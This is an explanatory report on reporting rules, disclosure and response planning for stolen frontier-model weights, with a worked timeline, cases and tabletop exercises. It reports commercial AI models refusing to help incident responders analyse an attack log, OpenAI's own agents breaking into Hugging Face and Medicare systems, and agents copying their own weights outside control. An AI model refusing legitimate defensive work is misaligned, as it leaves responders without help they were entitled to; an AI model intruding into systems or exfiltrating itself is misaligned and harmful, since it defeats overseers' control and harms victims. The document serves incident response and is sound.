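New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version treated the theft, accidental release or escape of model weights as a reportable incident in its own right, according to the National Law Review. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that wording with California's definition, under which such an incident is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

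In New York, developers must report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out that the 72 hours can start as soon as a developer knows facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, even if it is not yet certain. The act covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York, but that probably includes any model a large company offers nationally.

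Both states exempt these reports from their public records laws. The penalties apply only to large developers. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. These sums are small compared with the cost of training a leading model, so damage to a company's reputation may be a stronger reason to comply.

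### The European code covers theft itself

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office. The act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and doesn't mention stolen weights.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to comply with the EU AI Act. A developer that signs the code agrees to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning that the model was involved. This expressly includes the exfiltration of model weights, even if nobody is injured. The deadline for reporting disruption of critical infrastructure is two days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

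The first report covers the basic facts, such as the dates, the chain of events and the model involved. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report, including an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of the resolution. It's unclear when a theft of weights is resolved, since the thief may keep a copy forever. The sensible reading is that it's resolved when the developer has removed the intruder and finished its investigation.

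The code is voluntary, and developers may show that they comply with the act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The rules for new models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed could argue that a theft with no visible harm doesn't meet the act's definition of a serious incident. Even the code leaves the criteria for reporting unclear, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*. A signatory would find it hard to argue that the loss of its best model's weights wasn't serious, but it might make that argument about an old model that is worse than ones anybody can download.

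### Investors and critical infrastructure

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, requires publicly traded companies to disclose material cyber incidents. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must file a public notice within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, and it may not delay that decision unreasonably. The notice describes the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. The company can leave out technical details that would hinder its response.

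This rule covers a theft of weights even if it injures no one, provided the theft matters enough to investors to be "material". A theft that could ruin a company that depends on one model may not be material to a much larger company with many other products. The rule does not apply to developers without publicly traded shares. If a thief takes a private developer's weights from the servers of a listed cloud company, the cloud company has to judge whether the theft is material to its own investors.

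The Attorney General can delay the notice by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add up to 60 more days, but only if the risk is to national security. Any delay beyond 120 days needs an order from the SEC.

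AT&T received such delays in 2024. It learned in April that hackers had stolen the call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved a delay on 9 May and another on 5 June, and AT&T announced the theft on 12 July. By then the police had arrested at least one person. The delays gave investigators time to work, but customers waited almost three months to hear about the theft.

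A broader federal law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), will require companies to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of when they reasonably believe it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA has estimated that the law would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

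CIRCIA would probably apply to the theft of a leading model. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) lists information technology among the 16 sectors the law covers, and a substantial loss of confidentiality among the reportable incidents. But companies don't have to comply until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Lawyers expect it to take effect in early 2027.

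Some defence contractors have a separate duty to report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. The duty depends on which systems and information an incident affects, so an AI developer with a military contract does not necessarily have to report every theft.

| Rule | Who receives the report | What starts the clock | Status in December 2026 |
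|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Discovering an incident that has caused injury | In force |
| RAISE Act | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Reasonable belief that such an incident has occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code | The AI Office | Becoming aware that the model is involved | Voluntary; the EU can now enforce the act behind it |
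| SEC rule | Investors and the public | Deciding that the incident is material | In force |
| CIRCIA | CISA | Reasonable belief that a substantial incident has occurred | Final rule not yet in effect |

### A theft discovered on a Monday

Suppose that at nine in the morning on Monday, 7 December 2026, an American developer confirms that somebody has copied the weights of its best model. Nobody has been injured, and the thief is unknown. The developer sells access to the model in Europe and has signed the EU code. The intruder took no personal data. If they had, other laws would also apply, including European data protection rules with a 72-hour deadline.

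| Deadline | Duty | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 8 December, 9 a.m. | California's 24-hour warning | No, because the theft has injured nobody |
| Thursday 10 December, 9 a.m. | New York's 72-hour report | No, because the law isn't in force and there is no injury |
| Thursday 10 December, 9 a.m. | CIRCIA's 72-hour report | No, because the final rule isn't in effect |
| Thursday 10 December, 9 a.m. | Defence contractor's report to the Pentagon | Only if the theft affects systems or information that the contract rules cover |
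| Friday 11 December | Public notice under the SEC rule | Only if the developer's shares are publicly traded and it decides on Monday that the theft is material |
| Saturday 12 December | First report under the EU code | Yes |
| Tuesday 22 December | California's 15-day report | No, because the theft has injured nobody |
| Saturday 9 January 2027 | First update under the EU code | Yes, if the first report went in on 12 December and the incident is unresolved |

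If this developer is privately owned and the theft doesn't affect any defence work, it has to tell the AI Office in Brussels but none of the American authorities in the table. If it also hasn't signed the EU code, it may not have a clear duty to tell anyone. Its contracts might still require it to warn customers or investors. It can also report voluntarily, for example to the FBI or through the form that CISA updated in November, which asks about hacking techniques and insider threats.

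The developer's reporting duties change if the stolen model later causes injury or death. Suppose that on Monday, 1 March 2027, the police show the developer good evidence that criminals used the model in an attack that killed a hospital patient. Because the theft has now resulted in a death, the developer must report to New York by Thursday, 4 March, and to California by Tuesday, 16 March. If the attack is continuing and threatens other hospitals, the 24-hour deadline applies too.

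A real theft is unlikely to be as clear as this one. The developer might see a suspicious transfer on 7 December, find on 10 December that it came from a server holding the weights, and confirm the theft only on 21 December. Under the SEC rule, the developer could wait until it understood the basic facts before judging how important the theft was, as long as the delay was reasonable. Under a "reasonable belief" standard, as in CIRCIA, the reporting deadline could run from 10 December. This standard suits thefts of weights better, because gaps in the logs may prevent investigators from ever reaching a firm conclusion.

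### When a public notice could help the thief

The only public document on the timeline is the SEC notice, due on Friday. By then investigators may have found the intruder's route into the network but left it open to monitor it. An intruder who reads that the company has discovered the theft may erase evidence, abandon a rented server that the FBI was about to search, or copy the weights to more places.

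The developer should therefore contact the FBI on Monday, without waiting for its lawyers to decide whether the theft is material. The FBI handles requests for a delay and asks companies to apply as soon as they make that decision. The Attorney General has to find a substantial risk to national security or public safety, so an investigator's wish for secrecy isn't enough. The theft of weights for a model that could help with cyberattacks might well meet this test. If the Attorney General approved every possible extension, the notice would be due 120 days after 11 December, on 10 April 2027. Without approval, the developer has to file on Friday, though it can leave out the technical details that investigators most want to protect.

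The delay covers the public notice but not the report to the AI Office. The developer should discuss that report with the FBI before Saturday. Reporting to a foreign authority means more people know the secret, and it may be awkward for American investigators if they suspect a European company. But the AI Office has to protect confidential information, and it could help European governments prepare for attacks. The developer can leave a suspect's name out of its first report if the suspect's identity isn't yet established.

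### Should theft alone be enough?

There is a reasonable case for requiring a report only after somebody is hurt. A duty to report every suspected theft could produce many false alarms, especially if companies reported whenever they couldn't rule one out. A state office that collected detailed accounts of developers' weaknesses would also become a target for the spies who target those developers. And neither California's emergency office nor New York's financial regulator can recover stolen weights.

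These objections are better reasons for a narrow duty than for no duty. Only a few companies train models large enough to fall under either state's law, and a law could require a report only when a company reasonably believes that somebody has taken its weights. The first report could be short and leave out technical weaknesses. The state could pass it to federal agencies, as both laws already allow, and those agencies could begin warning the people who defend hospitals, banks and widely used software. An early report would be useful mainly because it would give those defenders more time.

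New York's earlier wording was better because it listed theft as a reportable incident. The amendment made the law easier to follow for companies that also operate in California, but the state could have adopted most of California's definitions and still kept theft on the list. CIRCIA may eventually close much of the gap, since it will probably cover a theft that injures no one. Until it takes effect, the American government depends largely on developers to report such thefts voluntarily.

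### OpenAI's undisclosed intrusion in 2023

Early in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The intruder didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024.

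According to the newspaper's sources, the executives saw no need to announce the incident because the intruder hadn't taken information about customers or partners. They also believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the incident a threat to national security.

The first reason is a fair argument against a public announcement, since customers had nothing to change or protect, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't tell the FBI privately. The second reason is weaker, because a company can easily mistake a state's hacker for a private one, and an individual can sell what they have stolen to a government. The FBI was in a better position than OpenAI to check both possibilities.

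Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, sent the board a memo after the intrusion, arguing that the company wasn't doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him, and he said the dismissal was politically motivated. The company denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal and disputed his description of its security. His account comes from one side of an employment dispute, but the newspaper's report supports his claim of an intrusion that outsiders didn't know about.

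The current state laws wouldn't have required OpenAI to report this theft either, because they cover weights and the intruder took know-how. The EU code might apply to a similar case today, but only if the breach was serious and sufficiently connected with a model. A few forum posts may be worth very little or may contain the idea behind the next model, and the company would judge which.

### When OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' systems

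In 2026 OpenAI had to disclose that its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had entered other organisations' systems. Although these incidents were not thefts of model weights, they show how a leading developer and its victims released information while still investigating.

The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. The company detected the intrusion early that week and published a notice on Thursday, 16 July. It said the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It was still checking whether the intruder had accessed customer or partner data, and promised to contact anyone affected. It had found no evidence of changes to public models. It had reported the intrusion to the police and recommended that users replace their access tokens and review recent account activity.

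Hugging Face knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they ran on or who was responsible. On 20 July OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own, and said so publicly the next day. On 26 August it published a technical report, alongside accounts by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
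| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its notice |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly connects its agents with the attack |
| August | OpenAI learns of the Medicare case |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports on the Hugging Face attack |
| 10 September | OpenAI reports the Medicare case to the Australian government |

Hugging Face's notice is a good example of early disclosure. Users could replace their tokens without knowing who had attacked the company, and Hugging Face separated what it had checked from what it was still checking. The notice also explained how the intruder got in, which was safe to publish because the company had already closed that route. Other companies could look for the same activity in their own records.

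Less reassuringly, somebody outside OpenAI later found activity by its agents from May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. A company searching its own records has to know what to look for, and it may stop once it has explained the incident it already knows about. Outsiders can check some of this work, but only if they receive enough detail to recognise the activity.

The other case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. Even ten days is more than three times the 72 hours that CIRCIA will allow for a report to CISA, though CIRCIA wouldn't have required a report to Australia.

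Reporting laws are poorly suited to cases where a company's agents break into another organisation, because they usually put the duty to report on the victim. The victim may not know about the intrusion, while the company does. The EU code is an exception because it also gives signatories five days to report cyberattacks involving their models. But the report goes to the AI Office, so a victim in Australia may not benefit unless the office passes it on.

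### Why companies disclose in stages

Companies often say they can't publish everything at once because they don't yet know what happened, which is true of most intrusions. But waiting for a complete account leaves customers exposed. A company that publishes early will probably have to correct something, as Fireworks AI did when it found that its intruders had reached incomplete models.

Critics mostly object when companies leave details out of their early account, as RSA did in its vague announcement, or are slow to correct it, as Microsoft was with its account of its stolen key. A company can avoid both problems by labeling its guesses and correcting them where readers first saw them. Its lawyers may worry that an admission will be used in court, but a misleading statement can also lead to a lawsuit.

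Companies also cite the wishes of victims, who may want to secure their systems and warn their customers before news of an intrusion appears. The developer should normally respect those wishes, for the same reason that federal agencies generally leave public notice to the victim of a cyberattack. But victims can express a wish only after somebody has told them about the intrusion, so this reason can justify delaying an announcement about the Medicare case, but not the delay in telling the Australian government.

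The victim's preference also shouldn't bind the developer indefinitely. A hospital might want to hide an intrusion to avoid embarrassment, while other hospitals using the same software face the same danger. The developer can warn them without naming the first hospital.

Unrepaired flaws are the best reason for holding back details. If a company explains how an intruder got in before anyone can fix the weakness, other intruders can use the same method. Security researchers often tell the software's maker privately and agree on a publication date, commonly about 90 days later. Critics reply that companies can withhold details of the flaw and still disclose the incident. They are usually right, because a company can announce an intrusion and tell customers which passwords to change without describing the weakness. But if a product is so specialised that naming it would show attackers where to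 look, it is safer to warn its users privately until the repair is ready.

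## Writing the plan and rehearsing it

A company will find it easier to publish an honest first account of an intrusion if somebody drafted one beforehand. Other decisions also benefit from preparation, because the people making them after a theft will have had little sleep and few reliable facts. A plan for stolen model weights should therefore settle in advance the decisions that staff can't make well under those conditions.

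### What a usable plan contains

| Item | What to write down | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Visible events that start the response, and the first action for each | Staff can act before they agree on what happened |
| Decision-maker and deputy | Who may disconnect servers, and how much lost business they may accept | An intruder can finish copying while staff look for somebody senior |
| Contact list | Private numbers for staff, suppliers, the FBI and CISA, kept on paper or on separate phones | The intruder may be reading the company's messages |
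| Inventory of copies | Where each copy is, which version it is, its hash and who can open it | Investigators need to know what the thief could have reached |
| Powers agreed with cloud providers | What a provider will do after a phone call, and whose call it will accept | Without an agreement, the provider may consult its lawyers for days |
| Draft notices | A separate text for each plausible version of the facts | Press officers under pressure will use whatever text they have |
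| Correction rule | Who checks old statements against new findings, and how soon a correction must appear | Otherwise, admitting a mistake is nobody's job |

A good trigger is something a person on duty can see, such as an unapproved account reading the full weights. "A confirmed theft" is a poor trigger because confirmation may take weeks or never come. The plan can call for more disruptive action as the evidence gets stronger. After an odd log entry, for example, staff might save the logs and tighten the limit on outgoing data. After a large unexplained transfer, they would disconnect the server. Alarms also have to reach somebody at any hour. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face spread over a weekend, and the company has since arranged for serious alarms to reach a responder within minutes on any day.

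The decision to disconnect a server can take longer than the theft. Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), says that an alert can arrive in seconds but the decision to take a working system offline can take an hour. In an hour, a connection of 1 gigabit per second can carry 450 gigabytes. If a developer wants no more than 10 gigabytes to leave before its managers decide, it has to cap the server's outgoing traffic at about 22 megabits per second or train the managers to decide faster. On 30 November 2026 CISA urged organisations to name the people authorised to contain an attack, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

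The named person needs guidance prepared in advance. Saul (2026), who runs the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers with incidents, recommends a decision tree that shows what staff can isolate without breaking the service and what would happen if they did nothing. A fairly junior deputy can follow such a tree. In an invented example, if the decision-maker and the deputy each have an independent 80 per cent chance of answering the phone within ten minutes, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of them will. That chance falls if the same event, such as a flight to a conference, can make both unreachable.

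The intruder who got into OpenAI's messaging system in 2023 could presumably have read any discussion there about how to remove him. The contact list should therefore come with a way to hold group calls that is separate from the usual messaging system. Somebody should also call the numbers every few months to check them, because people change jobs.

A poor inventory can make the response more disruptive as well as less effective. *AI-IRS*, an approach to incidents from Japan's AI safety institute, warns that organisations unsure how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than they need to. A developer that knows which servers hold weights can disconnect those and leave the others running.

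A contract can require a cloud provider to freeze the developer's machines and preserve their memory and disks at the developer's request, and to report any breach of the provider's own systems within hours. It can't give the developer the same power over another customer's machines, where the thief may be running the stolen model. For those machines, the plan should record what technical description the provider needs and which FBI office will make the request. The provider also needs a way to verify callers, such as ringing back on an agreed number, so that an attacker can't shut down the developer's service with a phone call.

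There should be at least four draft notices:

- The intruder used the model but did not copy it.
- Investigators can't rule out copying.
- Somebody has copied the weights.
- The intruder may have altered them.

In 1956 CIA staff wrote statements for several outcomes of a U-2 flight, but all used the same weather cover story. The writer should list under each draft the findings that would show it to be false, so that a press officer knows when to stop using it.

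A workable rule for corrections is to have someone other than the writer decide whether an error matters. If it does, the company publishes the correction within one working day, on the page where the error appeared, and sends it to everyone who received the original. Microsoft left its account of the stolen signing key uncorrected for six months because it thought the errors were immaterial, which this rule would not have allowed.

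A plan for a captured drone or field computer needs the same items with different contents. The trigger might be 15 minutes without contact over hostile territory. Ground staff must be able to start the response themselves, because any crew may be dead or under guard. They would call the radio network operator, who can block the device's logins, instead of a cloud provider. The inventory would be an exact copy of what technicians loaded before the mission, and the draft notices would go to other units that use the same keys or frequencies.

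### What developers and researchers have published

A developer has good reason to keep much of its plan private, since an intruder could exploit details such as who can disconnect which systems. It could still publish what triggers the plan and how often it rehearses. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that the industry's published safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalating a risk, and that nobody had set clear thresholds for declaring an emergency. Their paper dates from July 2025 and covers AI systems that escape human control, so it is only indirect evidence of how developers would handle a theft now.

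California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The law counts a theft as such an incident only if it injures someone, so a developer could probably comply without publishing anything about its response to a theft that has hurt nobody.

*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, includes sample playbooks and a matrix for recording who does each task and who must be consulted. The samples cover problems such as poisoned training data and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. A developer could use the same layout for a theft of weights.

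For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts to rank possible improvements in AI security. The experts ranked response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness but outside the ten most important. Both rankings seem right, because a playbook can't stop a thief or bring the weights back, but it costs very little compared with tamper-resistant hardware. Some of the researchers work for security companies that could profit from the study's recommendations, though a developer can write a playbook without buying anything.

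In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) argued that the government should put most of its effort into preventing theft, because nobody can "unrelease" model weights. They also recommended triggers, regular drills and a clearer division of work between agencies. Their argument for spending most of the money on prevention is persuasive, but it is a poor reason to postpone writing a plan, because a prepared developer can warn defenders sooner.

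### What the government has done since the AI Action Plan

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI, leads the July 2025 Action Plan's work on incident response. Two NIST officials, Raunak and Cihon (2026), presented the slides *AI Incident Management* at a workshop in May 2026. According to the slides, the task includes technical equipment such as "fly-away kits", which a response team takes to the victim's site. The slides list model theft as a cybersecurity incident and propose separate guidance for attacks on AI systems and for harm caused by misuse or malfunction.

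So far, the more detailed guidance concerns AI agents that exceed their instructions. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes them as the first government effort of this kind. The agencies advise companies to give agents as little access as possible, send their network traffic through a monitored gateway, and build ways to stop them quickly. They also advise companies to score the severity of incidents, hold drills, and assume that agents will often find and exploit gaps. The agencies are particularly concerned about the copying of model weights. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a company should confirm it has contained the agents before letting them resume work.

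These practices apply only when an agent does something that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to do. If an agent copies its own weights to an outside server unprompted, that is a "control incident". If a hacker tricks the agent into doing it, the agencies treat the agent as having followed instructions, so the copying is not primarily a control incident. The distinction helps investigators find the cause, but it is much less useful on the first night, when responders may see only a large transfer from an agent's account. A developer should therefore use the same instructions for the first hour in both cases and determine which case it is later.

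Guidance on attacks such as theft is further behind. NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It also plans to set up a group to share lessons, perhaps with workshops and tabletop exercises.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA's Nick Andersen gave no timeline for creating the information-sharing centre that the Action Plan proposed, and that agencies were still discussing a draft memo. In the meantime, companies can use CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), which predates the Action Plan. CISA checks the information that companies send, removes identifying details and may pass it on, with labels that limit how widely recipients can share it. CISA (2025) describes the process as voluntary.

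In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run by the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reports that companies will use it to avoid duplicating each other's searches for software flaws and to decide which flaws to fix first. Although the government did not set it up to respond to thefts, a developer whose model was stolen could also use its own copy to find flaws and send the results there.

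A developer's contact list should include both CISA and whoever represents the White House's new AI task force, because a call to one may not reach the other. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported on 2 November that the task force did not include CISA, and that experts thought it might struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result.

### When the responders' AI tools refused to help

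In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the attackers' agents left a log of more than 17,000 events, far too many for people to read quickly. The company's responders first sent parts of the log to leading commercial models, tools that many companies would expect to use. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and code for exploiting software flaws, and the filters could not distinguish somebody investigating an attack from somebody planning one.

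The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on the company's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. A team that discovers a model's refusals during an attack loses time finding, installing and checking another. The company advises others to have a suitable model ready beforehand.

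Subscribing to several commercial services might not solve this, since their filters may block the same material. It would help against the attacks described in ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*, which use up an organisation's allowance of AI processing so that its own staff can't use the service. CISA and four allied agencies recommend reserving capacity for incident response, spreading work over several providers and, for infrastructure operators, keeping a manual alternative.

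A leading developer can use its own models to help investigate a breach, but they may be on the servers that staff have just disconnected, or the intruder may have altered them. The developer therefore needs a copy on separate machines, with a hash that staff have verified. It can test the setup by giving the model the records of an old attack and checking whether it finds what the original investigators found.

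### RAND's exercises with officials

*Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), describes four runs of a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months beginning in spring 2025. Each run was a two-hour session for ten to sixteen people with no preparation. The participants played senior members of the National Security Council, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

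The exercise began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan if it had attacked, but they wanted its help in locking down networks if a rogue AI was responsible. They could hardly do both, so they looked for measures that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. A developer can sort its own options in the same way. It should save logs and replace exposed credentials whoever the thief is, but sanctions have to wait until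 the thief is identified.

The participants wanted a plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. They said the United States had not done the thinking or built the capabilities needed to produce or carry out such a plan. In two runs they also wanted a strategy for informing the public but disagreed about its content. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

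These complaints are useful evidence, but they don't show that a plan would have improved the decisions, because no group had one. Smith and colleagues count 50 participants, of whom 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere and 17 were current or former officials. Eleven of those officials were in the same run. RAND intends to give later groups ready-made playbooks to criticise, which would be a better test.

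RAND held a related series of exercises for European officials with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented model with government backing, for cyberattacks. Then an equally capable model appeared that anyone could download, with few safeguards. The government could no longer limit the danger by pressing one developer, and it would face much the same problem after a theft of model weights.

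The European officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They also depended on what the developer chose to tell them about its model. They found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than a general warning or silence. All three findings support items in the table above, though the evidence for a threshold is weaker because officials who have just struggled without one will naturally ask for it.

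CISA has used exercises to improve a document as well as to collect requests. Its first AI exercise, on 13 June 2024, had more than 50 participants from government and industry. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that the scenario included AI-assisted phishing and an employee tricked into downloading a malicious model. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*, companies tried out a draft of the collaboration playbook in a second exercise. A laboratory should likewise test a draft of its own plan in an exercise, while the plan is still easy to change.

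### Exercises on stolen weights, and their limits

Public exercises on the theft of weights seem scarce. One example is Nexus SecOps' *SC-112*, which has no named author and is a training outline, not a record of what participants did. It is for six to eight people and takes three or four hours. In the scenario, a trusted engineer with four years at the company steals a model worth $45 million. The cast includes lawyers and personnel staff as well as security specialists, which is sensible because the company has to investigate one of its own employees.

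A tabletop exercise can reveal that two people each think the other will call the FBI, or that the only copy of the plan is on the disconnected network. It can't show whether the alarms work, so staff have to test them by copying a harmless file as large as the weights and seeing whether anyone notices. They should also disconnect a test server and ring the cloud provider's emergency number on a Sunday. Exercises also predict an adversary's behaviour poorly, because the thief in a scenario does only what the scenario's writer thought of.

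### A two-hour exercise for a laboratory

A useful session can be short. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, has designed a 60-minute role-play about a failing AI system. The following exercise allows half an hour for each of three messages and another half-hour to revise the plan. It is set in an invented laboratory whose best model takes up one terabyte.

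| Message | Decision | Mistake it should expose |
|---|---|---|
| **Saturday, 2.10 a.m.** A server holding weights has sent 40 gigabytes to an unknown address in three hours. Disconnecting it would cut off a third of customers. The decision-maker is on a flight. | Disconnect now, or investigate first? | Waiting for somebody senior |
| **Saturday, 3 p.m.** The transfer has stopped, but five days of logs are missing. A journalist asks whether somebody has stolen the model and wants an answer within an hour. | What can the company say, and whom should it tell first? | Presenting a lack of evidence as good news |
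| **Thursday, 11 a.m.** The transfer came from a backup that isn't on the inventory. It holds an early version without safeguards. On Monday the company told customers that the model involved would refuse dangerous requests. | Who needs the correction, and in what order? | Leaving a false statement in place until the investigation ends |

When the exercise reaches the early hours of Saturday, somebody may point out that the 40 gigabytes taken is only 4 per cent of the file. But if the thief compressed the file to a sixteenth of its size, 40 gigabytes would hold 64 per cent of its contents. The facilitator should check that the group would disconnect the server without switching it off.

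People answering the journalist's question can easily mistake a lack of evidence of theft for evidence that none happened. The Washington Times (2024) reports a second-hand example from Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that assessed AI risks for the State Department. He said that a laboratory's security official was unconcerned about Chinese theft because no models resembling the laboratory's work had emerged in China. The group should use the draft notice for a theft that investigators can't rule out.

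Thursday's message changes both the danger and what the group needs to tell the public. The group should tell the government first, then warn the likely victims and correct its statement to customers the same day. The facilitator, playing the FBI, can ask for two days of silence about the backup. The group could agree and still withdraw the claim about safeguards, because it can withdraw the claim without revealing where the copy was.

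Participants in a rehearsal should use the actual plan and contact list. If somebody says "we'd call the cloud provider", the facilitator should ask for the number and the name of the person who will answer. A notetaker should record how long each decision took and who made it. At the end, the group should assign a person and a date to every change to the plan.

The laboratory should repeat the exercise with different facts, and in some sessions the Saturday transfer should turn out to be a routine backup. Participants then have to explain to a third of their customers why the service went down, and decide whether they would disconnect the server again on the same evidence.
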